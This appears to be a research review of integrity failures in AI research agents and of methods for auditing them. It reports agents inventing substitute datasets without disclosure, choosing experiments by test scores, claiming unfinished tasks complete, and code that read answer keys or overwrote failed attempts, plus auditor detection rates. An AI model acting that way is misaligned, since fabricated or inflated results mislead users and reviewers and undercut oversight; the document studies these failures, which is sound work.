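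Another test checked whether agents peeked at the test answers. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limits even a perfect method to an accuracy of about 80% or 70%. A score well above the limit would suggest that the agent had used the answers. Neither of the two agents peeked in its 20 runs. But in four runs The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, because it had tested its methods on a small part of the data or on data that it had made up. A reader would think the method had beaten the best known result by 20 to 30 points.

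Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not disclose it in either paper. In one run it made up a dataset and reported an accuracy of 66%, below the limit of 70%. The score does not look suspicious, and the researchers found the substitution only by reading the code. In its logs, the agent gave faster training or prototyping as the reason.

A third test gave the agents two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the errors in the test labels so that one measure came out lower. An agent biased towards good results would report only the higher one. When the prompt listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist-v2 usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and chose other measures. Luo and colleagues found that the agents' choices in this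 test were arbitrary, with no sign that they favoured the higher score.

### Choosing experiments by their test scores

The clearest evidence of selection came from how each system chooses which experiments to develop or report. In both systems, a language model scores the candidates and has access to their results on the test data. Machine-learning researchers are supposed to choose between methods using separate validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Choosing by test results favors methods that did well partly by luck, so the winner's test score tends to overstate its performance.

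The researchers ranked five candidates from each of 20 projects. At first, the candidate with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. Then the researchers reversed the order of the test scores, so that this candidate had the worst one, and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
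|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the worst candidate unless that candidate had the best test score. When it did, the system chose it about half the time. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. The 200 trials in each column are ten repeats of 20 projects, so they are not fully independent and the published significance levels are overstated. Even so, the shifts are too large to be due to chance.

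This bias comes from the systems' design, and developers could remove much of it by hiding the test results from the scoring step. The experiment tested that step on its own, with altered scores, so it doesn't show how much selection inflated the results in finished papers.

Luo and colleagues describe substitute data, but NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* goes further than that evidence and reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. Jones (2026), in *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则*, a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*, adds that the cause was sometimes more mundane. Data went missing when one part of a system handed work to another, and the system generated replacements. Developers of both agents told *Science* that people must oversee such systems and should not publish the output as it stands.

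### How well an audit detects the pitfalls

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could spot the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half with it and half without. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so the researchers planted them by editing the code and logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

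| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Pitfalls caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30% |

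The paper alone was little help, since guessing would be right half the time. Jones gives the accuracy with the logs as about 80%, but the study's overall accuracy is 74.0%. Jones's figure may be the one for data leakage, or the 78.3% of pitfalls caught.

Selection by test score was the hardest pitfall to catch, even with the logs, and false alarms matter more outside the experiment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain undisclosed selection. At the experiment's detection and false-alarm rates, the auditor would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 243 of the other 900, so about four in five of its warnings would be false. A stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was small even in 2025, might do better, but planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

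### Near-identical runs in InnovationEval

In Luo and colleagues' study, the software included the selection step. In one case from InnovationEval, a test by the research institute Epoch AI, the agents did the selecting themselves. InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The comparison technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time.

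The agents' own reports were more favourable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who summarise Owen's full report, say that agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, the kind of selection that exaggerates results most. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

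The transcripts also show that the agents were aware of what they were doing, which makes the omission harder to excuse than a number copied from the wrong line of a file. But an agent can know that it is picking the best of several runs without recognising that this misleads the reader, as plenty of human researchers have done. InnovationEval has so far used only one human paper for comparison, so it can't show how common the practice is.

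Selection also happens between projects. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes agents that worked on four research ideas, of which three failed and one became a published paper. The researchers disclosed the failures, but a reader who found only the published paper would overestimate how often the agents succeed.

### Do agents admit that work is unfinished?

An agent can also mislead by not disclosing that it left a task unfinished. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), by the Apodex Team, tested 12 models on 97 scientific tasks in fields such as quantum chemistry and materials science. Each task supplies the data and lists everything the agent must deliver, such as a report, a results table, figures and working code. A run passes only if the deliverables meet every requirement. The team develops one of the models tested, which did not rank first.

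The best systems passed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%), although the highest average score was 87.9 out of 100, so most runs came close but missed something. Of the Claude Code runs that didn't pass, 75.5% ended with a statement that the work was complete.

新浪网's *AI科学家会撒谎吗* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that agents claimed completion in 90.1% of the runs that passed, more than 78% of those that scored between 50 and 99.9, and 61.2% of those that scored below 50. Only 1.5% of the failed runs ended with an admission that the work was unfinished.

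Ten models ran in Claude Code, for a total of 970 runs, of which 121 passed based on the models' pass rates. These figures imply that agents claimed completion in about 109 of the runs that passed and 641 of the 849 that failed. Of the 750 runs with such a claim, 14.5% had passed, compared with 12.5% of all runs, so a user can learn almost nothing from the agent's closing message about whether the task is done.

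Most of these claims may not be dishonest. An agent that overlooked one requirement out of many would not have known its work was unfinished. This explanation is less plausible for runs that scored below 50. Agents claimed completion less often in these runs, which suggests that they sometimes notice a serious failure, but they seldom say so plainly. The tasks also end with a message to a user rather than a research paper, which would give the agent more room to describe what went wrong.

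### Seeds and error bars

An honest paper reports the uncertainty in its results, meaning how much they might differ if the experiments were run again. For machine-learning experiments, this requires at least the number of seeds, the spread of the scores and an explanation of the error bars. The paper should also report how many variants the agent tried, because the best variant may have scored highest partly by luck, and the spread across its runs doesn't account for that.

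The AI Scientist-v2 repeats the winning experiment with new seeds, which removes some of this luck. In the example where removing duplicates does nothing, the average of five new runs would show no gain. If the agent instead averaged the lucky run with four new ones, a false gain of about 0.2 points (1.1 divided by 5) would remain.

New seeds cannot correct for a method that happens to suit the test questions, because every rerun uses the same questions. A paper can therefore report narrow error bars around an inflated score. To correct for this, the agent needs fresh test data, such as the seventh model in *cua-speedrun*.

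Few of the write-ups that Luo and colleagues collected gave readers enough to judge whether selection had affected the results. Agent Laboratory reported training accuracy in five of its 20 runs of the noisy-label test and validation accuracy in 12. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither in any of its 20. If a method has much better test results than validation results, selection is a likely explanation, but a reader who gets only the test score can't make the comparison.

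Rubrics differ in how they assess uncertainty. *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 AI research tasks, assesses it along with correctness, performance and output quality. *Into the Unknown* requires a separate training log for each seed, which is more useful than error bars alone. The BiCA paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% that came from a random number generator. It would have met a requirement for only a spread and a p-value, but meeting a requirement for separate training logs would have meant inventing those too.

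### Hedged conclusions with the wrong explanation

Agents often hedge their conclusions, but they can hedge the wrong claims. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) studies this with a physics simulation in which a light detector buried in ice records when each photon from a passing particle arrives. The agent must find out whether the arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons. They can, because a larger share of a muon's photons arrives within about a nanosecond of the first one.

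Eulig ran 20 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two other frontier models. He looked for cases where the agent's result held up but its explanation contradicted its own data, or where it claimed a general rule after testing only one or two distances. He found four among the first 20 and three among the other eight. (The conference abstract of *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* gives four of eight. The fuller text excludes one attempt because its result failed on its own data, which probably explains the difference.)

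Three of the four Opus cases came from the five attempts in which the agent had no hints about what to measure. These agents calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At a distance of 10 metres the shares averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. Muons actually produce the sharper burst, with a share of 0.37 arriving within one nanosecond of the first photon, compared with 0.17 for electrons. Electrons produce more photons, so a few late ones stretch the time range, and most of the others then fall in its first quarter. Each agent had the data to calculate the one-nanosecond shares, but none did.

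Some of these agents had said that their measure might not work at every distance. That caveat was accurate, but it did not cover the error, which was about why the measure works. A judge that rewards papers for stating their limitations would have given credit for the caveat and could easily have missed the error.

In another attempt, the instructions included a false hint that electrons have the larger share of early photons. The agent checked the hint and correctly rejected it. It then used the overall spread of arrival times instead, claiming that muon light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own table gave 6.73 at 10 metres. An agent may therefore check a claim in its instructions more carefully than one of its own.

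Eulig suggests two checks. One repeats the analysis under conditions the agent did not test, and the other recalculates the result with a measure known to be correct. Together they flagged all seven cases, but he designed them while looking at the same 28 attempts, and the second works only when someone already knows the right answer. He also did the coding alone and studied a single problem, so the rates may not apply to other research.

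### Evidence of candour

The same studies also include honest reporting. All five of Eulig's agents given the false hint rejected it and said so. Five others received the correct measure and noted that it looked unreliable at 25 metres, where each event produces only about four photons. A pooled sample of roughly 500 events per particle confirmed that the difference there was within the margin of error.

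In Luo and colleagues' noisy-label test, Agent Laboratory reported test accuracies within half a point of 50%, about what guessing would score, in five of its 20 runs. It didn't hide these failures. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes hundreds of agents sharing a preprint server, where 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Agents may even benefit from reporting negative results, since AI reviewers tend to treat admitting them as a strength.

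*Into the Unknown* also provides little evidence that selective reporting is a leading fault. It has no category of integrity failure specifically for omitted runs. The closest category, misleading comparisons or conclusions, covers about a quarter as many papers as disagreement between paper and code. But its agents had less freedom to report selectively than those in InnovationEval, because of the rules on planning and reporting every setting.

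The count may also be low because nearly all the submissions had incomplete records. The judge can detect that an agent left out a planned setting by comparing the paper with the plan file. But if the agent deleted its failed runs or never saved them, a paper based on the remaining runs would match its files.

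## Does recording evidence during the research make the report more faithful?

An auditor of a finished paper has to work out which file each number came from. The agent could instead record the source of each claim as it writes. In the film-review study, it would attach a note to "85.0%" naming the summary file and the line that holds the mean. A program could then check the number against that line before the sentence went into the paper.

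Recording a link from each number to its source removes much of the guesswork in tracing it. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched agents' files for deliberately altered numbers, nearly nine in ten still matched something. A link narrows the search to one place, but it may point to the wrong one. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) therefore separates provenance coverage (whether claims have a traceable source) from provenance soundness (whether the source supports the claim). An agent that linked every number to the wrong run would have full coverage but no soundness.

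### How ScientistOne writes a paper

The most developed example is ScientistOne, a research agent built by Meng and colleagues at Google. It follows a standard they call Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to be traceable to a source through recorded steps. The table shows how they check the four types of claim, both during writing and in a separate audit of finished papers.

| Claim | Check during writing | Check in the audit |
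|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Compare the number with the log line or result named as its source | Rerun the code and compare the main score |
| Citation | Ask an LLM whether the cited paper's abstract supports the statement | Look up whether the publication exists |
| Methodological | Compare the wording with a passage of the experiment log | Ask LLMs whether the method section describes the code |
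| Conclusion | Ask an LLM to look for overstatement | None |

ScientistOne starts with two to four papers, follows citations to several thousand candidates, and reads up to 100 in full. It takes its references from a scholarly database, not from the model's memory. It then develops solutions in parallel, picks the highest-scoring one that follows the task's rules, and runs ablations on it.

Next, an LLM drafts an outline that tags every factual claim with its source. A program checks that each source exists and that the main score matches the best run. Another LLM call looks for problems that a program can't detect, such as contradictions and unfair baselines. A rewriting step then corrects, softens or drops any claims that failed these checks. This cycle runs at most twice, and the system abandons the paper if too few claims have support.

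ScientistOne then writes the full text. Paraphrasing can introduce new errors, so its Claim Verifier checks the draft against the tags. It drops claims without a source, and an LLM rewrites sentences that don't match their source. The system finally removes the tags, so a reader needs its working files to trace a claim to its source.

Meng and colleagues report that 627 of the 639 numbers in 15 papers (98.1%) matched their tagged log lines. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". But the check allows a difference of 5%, so in the film-review study, a tag on 85.0% would pass even if it pointed to the baseline's 84.2% or the best run's 86.1%. The main score has a separate check, but for other numbers the test is better at catching invented numbers than mix-ups between similar runs.

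### The comparison of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four open-source systems on five problems in computer systems, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud providers. Every system used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attempted each problem three times, so each produced 15 papers. Each problem came with a program that scores solutions, which an auditor could easily rerun to check a result.

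The audit accepts a paper's score if it is within 1% of the rerun's score or within three standard deviations of repeated runs, whichever range is wider. It leaves out one problem whose score depends on hardware speed, so each system has 12 papers for this check. In addition to the checks in the table above, LLMs vote on whether the code breaks the task's rules, for instance by hard-coding answers to known test cases.

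| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

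Tagging should prevent several of the baselines' failures. DeepScientist had tools for looking up references but never used them in its 15 runs, and 21% of its references don't exist. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent isn't shown the logic of the final code, so it invents descriptions. One of its papers describes a scheduling method called STAR with three special techniques, none of which is in the code, although the reported score was within about 3% of the rerun. In four of AI Scientist-v2's papers, the writing step reported the score of a variant other than the submitted one. One of these papers reported 25.39, but the selected solution had scored 22.79.

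But some of the gap has other causes. AutoResearchClaw and AI Scientist-v2 share the lowest rate of confirmed scores, 42%. Some of AutoResearchClaw's reruns crashed because helper files were missing, so those scores could not be confirmed but may still be correct. AI Scientist-v2 was built for training machine-learning models, and Meng and colleagues had to adapt it heavily. They also picked its best solution by their own rule, which in all 15 runs chose a different algorithm from the one the writing step had used, and they did not regenerate the papers. They advise readers to ignore its results on task rules and method descriptions. Its score results deserve some caution too.

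On each check, at least one baseline came close to ScientistOne. DeepScientist had 11 of 12 scores confirmed, AI-Researcher had 12 of 15 matching methods, and AI Scientist-v2 had no invented references. With so few papers, the gaps of one or two could be due to chance. ScientistOne stands out because it did well on every check.

The same people built ScientistOne and designed the audit, and both follow the same standard, so the system was built to pass checks like these. People reviewed every fault flagged by three of the checks and a sample of the judgements on method descriptions, but nobody searched systematically for faults the audit had missed. It missed at least one in ScientistOne's own papers, where the code for one paper rearranged data to exploit a gap in the scoring program and only one of five LLM judges noticed.

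Only one of ScientistOne's method sections doesn't match its code. It describes an "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the code is a fixed routing procedure that never calls a language model. The Claim Verifier may have missed this because it compares method descriptions with the experiment log.

The audit does not check conclusions, which Meng and colleagues list as an open problem. The gap shows in the scores from an AI reviewer that several of them had helped to build, which gave ScientistOne's three papers on one problem 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues blame the low scores on exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which cannot be tested by comparing numbers. ScientistOne's average soundness score was 2.3 out of 4, compared with 1.1 to 1.9 for the baselines. The extra checking did not make the papers easier to read, as ScientistOne's clarity score was 3.0 and three of the four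 baselines scored 3.1.

### Is the record responsible for the difference?

ScientistOne differs from the other systems in many ways, and the study includes no version of it without the tags. Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) come closer in *YouRA* to isolating the effect of recording evidence. Their research agent keeps its hypotheses, test results, failures and pointers to evidence in a single file that every later stage reads. They tested the agent on ten topics from *MLR-Bench* with three Claude models, then replaced the file with a short summary in the model's working context.

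Four LLM judges scored the papers with access to the code and logs. Without the file, the average overall score fell by 1.0 to 1.3 points out of 10, depending on the model. Soundness fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points and clarity by at most 0.3. But removing any of three other components, such as access to outside tools, also lowered the overall score significantly, and Woo and colleagues could not rank the four components. Quality scores also measure faithfulness only indirectly.

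The count of false statements gives less support to record-keeping. LLM judges flagged possible hallucinations in 30 papers per system, and people confirmed about three quarters of a sample of 270 flags. After correcting for false alarms, Woo and colleagues estimate 317 hallucinations for YouRA, 429 for *MLR-Bench*'s own agent and 298 for AI Scientist-v2. AI Scientist-v2 has no comparable file, but the difference between it and YouRA is within the margin of error.

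Two independent AI analyses agreed that 27 of YouRA's 30 papers used real data, compared with 17 for AI Scientist-v2 and 11 for *MLR-Bench*'s agent. YouRA also has a detector that looks for made-up data and hard-coded results after each run and sends the agent back to fix them, so the file may not explain the difference.

### More claims that can be checked

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Xcientist, which records evidence earlier. It draws ideas from an evidence graph, a database built from about 50,000 computer science papers. The graph links methods to their baselines, datasets and limitations, and keeps the original passages. Xcientist then turns each idea into validation contracts, which specify the comparisons to run and the files the agent must produce. In the film-review study, a contract might require that the two conditions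 differ only in whether duplicates are removed, and that all ten result files exist. A separate validator inspects the files before the work continues.

Wang and colleagues use "claim drift" to mean a mismatch between a claim and its support that the agent leaves unresolved. It can arise between a source and an idea, an idea and the code, or an experiment and a conclusion. In a traffic-forecasting study, for example, Xcientist planned to add corrections to an existing model, but its first version replaced the model and did worse. Attributing that result to the planned corrections would have been claim drift. Later versions restored the original model.

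They audited Xcientist and three other systems on three research tasks. Their drift rate is

(confirmed mismatches + unverifiable claims) / claims checked

Xcientist had the lowest drift rate in all nine combinations of task and type of drift. Its rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, and the other systems' rates ranged from 10.0% to 100%. But the formula for the rate counts a missing file as heavily as a false statement, and most of the difference came from missing evidence.

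To separate the two, Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on every claim the first audit had left unverifiable. Adding up their published counts gives this picture:

| | Xcientist | Three other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 362 | 344 |
| First audit, confirmed mismatches | 3 (0.8%) | 14 (4.1%) |
| First audit, unverifiable | 26 (7.2%) | 172 (50.0%) |
| After the wider search, confirmed mismatches | 4 (1.1%) | 48 (14.0%) |
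| After the wider search, unverifiable | 3 (0.8%) | 25 (7.3%) |

A wider search found support for 113 of the 172 claims by the other systems that the first audit could not verify. Much of Xcientist's apparent lead therefore reflects how easily an auditor could find the evidence. Easier checking is still useful, since a reader with limited time is in much the same position as the first auditor. But Xcientist still had fewer confirmed mismatches after the wider search, so recording evidence may be associated with more accurate claims as well as easier checking.

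Xcientist's builders ran the audit, so this evidence has the same weakness as the ScientistOne comparison. Each system also made its own claims, and some may have been easier to support. When people reviewed 20 of the labels, they changed six, all to "supported", which suggests the automated audit was too harsh. Wang and colleagues say their results do not show how much the graph or the contracts contributed.

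The contracts cover conclusions, which ScientistOne's audit leaves out. Before claiming that one component of a method helps, Xcientist must compare results with and without it. One of its studies produced a memory system for language models that raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391. Some of the component tests were missing, so Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the system as a whole.

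### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

The largest test of record-keeping so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors (listed in Torres, 2026). According to Maier, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for 12 weeks, and the agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. The agents recorded in a ledger which output file each of 1.92 million reported numbers came from. Most experiments used small language models with downloadable weights, so others could check the results by running code.

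Maier reports that agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. He does not say how many claims they tested or what share of all reported numbers the ledger covered.

The conclusions were much weaker. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented a statistically non-significant result as proof of no effect. In the film-review study, the same mistake would turn "we found no significant difference in five runs" into "removing duplicates has no effect". A journal run by the agents flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. Some agents plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on access to a model and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The ledger could have linked each of those errors to the correct file even though the interpretation was wrong.

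Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. Two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies about two points higher out of 10 than matched human preprints on rigour and on how well claims fit the evidence. But Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. If all the laboratories used the ledger, as his description implies, the ledger alone did not produce the advantage.

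The ratings are weak evidence because the two models read only the text. In the same study, all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a simple test using text with scrambled words.

### Can a correct link support a bad result?

The main objection to all these systems is that a link shows only that someone recorded a number, and the experiment may still be unsound. In the *Co-Alignment* paper, the reported success rate of 85.5% came from a random number generator. If the program had saved its output, the rate would have linked perfectly to the file, and only a comparison with the code would have exposed the problem.

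The 936-agent study contains several cases of this kind. When the agent-run journal's reviewers were unavailable, its editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it found that the code in each did not match the claims. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

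A guest editor also turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the saved data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. A report's numbers can therefore match the saved files exactly even when its conclusion fails a simple test.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that a record may be incomplete. If an agent edits a file by hand or calls a tool outside the logging software, the step isn't recorded. The agent may also log a tidier reason than the one it acted on. Even a complete record can contain a biased measurement. Some studies use language models in place of survey respondents, and replications have found effects in the right direction but consistently too large. This error appears only when someone compares the results with those from real people, even if every step was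 recorded.

*ResearchLoop* (2026) presents a system that works within this limit. The system states a claim as fact in the paper only if the type, source and scope of the evidence fit the claim. Otherwise, it keeps the claim as a hypothesis or limitation. *ResearchLoop* does not say that this improves the research. It notes that showing the system records its files is different from showing that recording files makes results easier to reproduce, and that each claim needs its own evidence.

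The objection is correct, but it is more about the quality of the experiment than the faithfulness of the report. Recorded evidence also helps others find unsound experiments. The editor could expose the three submissions quickly because their code was available. Reviewers who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the limitation.

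### What venues can demand

Readers benefit from these records only if someone publishes them. Of the projects covered by *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% disclosed code, but only 38% disclosed random seeds and execution traces. The survey argues that seeds and traces are more useful than code for catching invented results, because plausible code can accompany a number that no run produced. An auditor can compare the paper with a logged run that has a fixed seed and a saved output file.

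Conferences and journals could require such files. The Agents4Science conference ran automated code audits, but nearly half of its accepted papers had no available code, so the conference evidently did not require authors to share code.

Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched MoltJournal, a server for papers written by AI agents, in November 2026. Torres reports that software enforces the server's five rules and writes every submission, review and decision to a public log. The log shows how a paper was judged, but the agent would have to supply a record of the experiments.

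Disclosing that an AI wrote a paper is a weaker requirement than recording evidence during the research. Kong and colleagues argue that, as AI assistance becomes routine, the important questions are disclosure, attribution and responsibility. But disclosure does not help a reader tell whether a reported 85.0% is the mean of five runs or the best of them.

Even a complete set of links would not reveal the runs an agent leaves out. A proposal by Bisht and colleagues, described in *Autonomous Research Agents*, could help by having AI systems register hypotheses in a central repository before testing them. If agents also had to register the datasets they planned to use, a reader of the film-review paper could see that the paper had left out the second collection of reviews.

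## How far can the audits and the published rates be trusted?

The 84% failure rate in *Into the Unknown* depends on one judge. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra grade every submission, including the 15 written by an agent running the same model, and OpenAI's two agents scored highest. To test how much the judge mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from a different company regrade some of the papers.

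### A second judge

They took 30 submissions, three or four from each agent. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, graded them with the official instructions, rubric and scoring code. It passed 12 papers on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 passes | Claude Opus 5.5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra passes | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra fails | 7 | 17 |

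On individual integrity items, the two judges agreed 81% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38. Most items pass, so two judges who passed items at random, at the same rates as these judges, would agree on about 70% of them.

If the shares in this table held for all 135 submissions, Claude Opus 5.5 would have passed about 50 of them, compared with the 21 that GPT-6 Astra passed, and the failure rate would be roughly 62% instead of 84%. Thirty papers are too few for a precise estimate. Nobody has checked which judge was right on the 438 items where they disagreed, so GPT-6 Astra may be too strict or Claude Opus 5.5 too lenient.

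Some of the disagreement may be noise, because Claude Opus 5.5 graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that each judge grades consistently when it regrades a paper, but their evidence for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from four papers. In a larger test, Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 87% of the submissions, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 5.5.

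Oddly, Claude Opus 5.5 judged individual integrity items more consistently (93% against 88%). The strict rule, under which one failed item fails the whole paper, probably explains this. If the judge reverses one failed item, a paper that failed five still fails, but a paper that failed only that one passes. A lenient judge leaves more papers close to the boundary between passing and failing.

The strict rule also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each sound item, about 30% of faultless papers with 18 items would fail (1 − 0.98¹⁸). Voting over four gradings removes many random errors, but not a misreading the judge repeats every time.

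### Does a judge favour its own company's agents?

The table shows the average share of integrity items that each judge failed in the 30 papers.

| Agents | Papers | Failed by GPT-6 Astra | Failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents first. The Anthropic judge has no obvious reason to favour them, so their lead is unlikely to come only from a judge preferring its own company's work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' rule-based checker also certified the largest share of numbers for those agents.

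Measured in percentage points, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, failing their items at a rate 8.6 points lower than GPT-6 Astra did. This could be favouritism, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and leniency could lower the failure rate of OpenAI's agents by at most 3.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 63% fewer items than GPT-6 Astra did for OpenAI's agents, 51% fewer for Anthropic's and 13% fewer for the open-weight models, which does not look like favouritism towards Anthropic.

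Part of the gap between agents may also come from the software around them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that an automatic check for finished work failed to run for some of the Claude agents much more often than for others.

### Do the judges agree with people?

Lee and colleagues also compared their grading with the judgement of the scientists who had set the tasks. Each scientist read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own paper. The rubrics covered all 41 of the scientists' judgements on whether a paper had met its goal, and the automatic judge agreed with every one. The rubrics covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists listed, and the judge agreed on 83% of those.

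The comparison with scientists supports the judge's grading of the science more than its grading of integrity. The scientists answered questions about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, but weren't asked to compare a paper's numbers with its logs. The comparison also starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it can't show how many of the judge's criticisms a scientist would reject.

Agreement was lowest on overall quality and impact, where the rubrics covered 75% of the criticisms and the judge agreed on 64% of those. Some of the criticisms the rubrics missed concerned clarity. For example, one scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story or lead the reader through its findings, a problem no rubric item could capture.

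Salunkhe and colleagues tested their AI auditor more directly. Three people graded 396 attempts to reproduce published results, one person per attempt, without seeing the auditor's score. The auditor's judgments of whether the agent had succeeded matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82. Judges that only compare manuscripts can be far less stable. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an evaluation of the research system AI-Researcher in which the share of its papers rated comparable to the human originals ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model judged them.

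Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should read the full record of what an agent did instead of relying on its final score. They say the log should also include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because graders can be inconsistent or apply brittle rules. They cite CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results, where overly strict margins of error understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. Lee and colleagues published all the submissions with the judge's verdicts and reasons, which made the regrading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues possible.

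### Why the published rates differ so much

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate, at least one violation in 299 of 300 research runs. One AI agent reads the whole record of a run and proposes violations, and a second agent, running a different company's model, verifies them. They look for 14 kinds of violation, such as presenting an old idea as new or tuning a method on test data.

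| System tested | Date | Failure rate | What counts as a failure | Verifier | Cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 2026 | 0.4% of claims, 10.0% of papers | Files contradict the data, procedure or number (FabScore) | Claude Code | Papers without code |
| The AI Scientist | 2024 | 13.9% of claims, 43.3% of papers | Same | Same | Same |
| Agents4Science, accepted papers | 2025 | 11.7% of claims, 59.3% of papers | Same | Same | Same |
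| Agents4Science, rejected papers | 2025 | 53.6% of claims, 81.5% of papers | Same | Same | Same |
| *MLR-Bench*'s coding agent | 2025 | 80% of 10 experiments | Synthetic or placeholder data instead of the planned experiment | The benchmark's developers | All but ten hand-picked topics |
| AutoSOTA | 2026 | 29% of project folders | Code inconsistent with the report | Claude models and three researchers | 92 of 188 folders, with essential files missing |
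| Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code (ResearchArena) | 2026 | 5%, 31% and 77% of papers | A result or setting that disagrees with the files | Two researchers | None |
| Nine agents (*Into the Unknown*) | 2026 | 20% of items, 84% of papers | Any item failed or undecided | GPT-6 Astra | None |
| Six agents (*RIDAR*) | 2026 | 99.7% of runs | Any of 14 kinds of violation | GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

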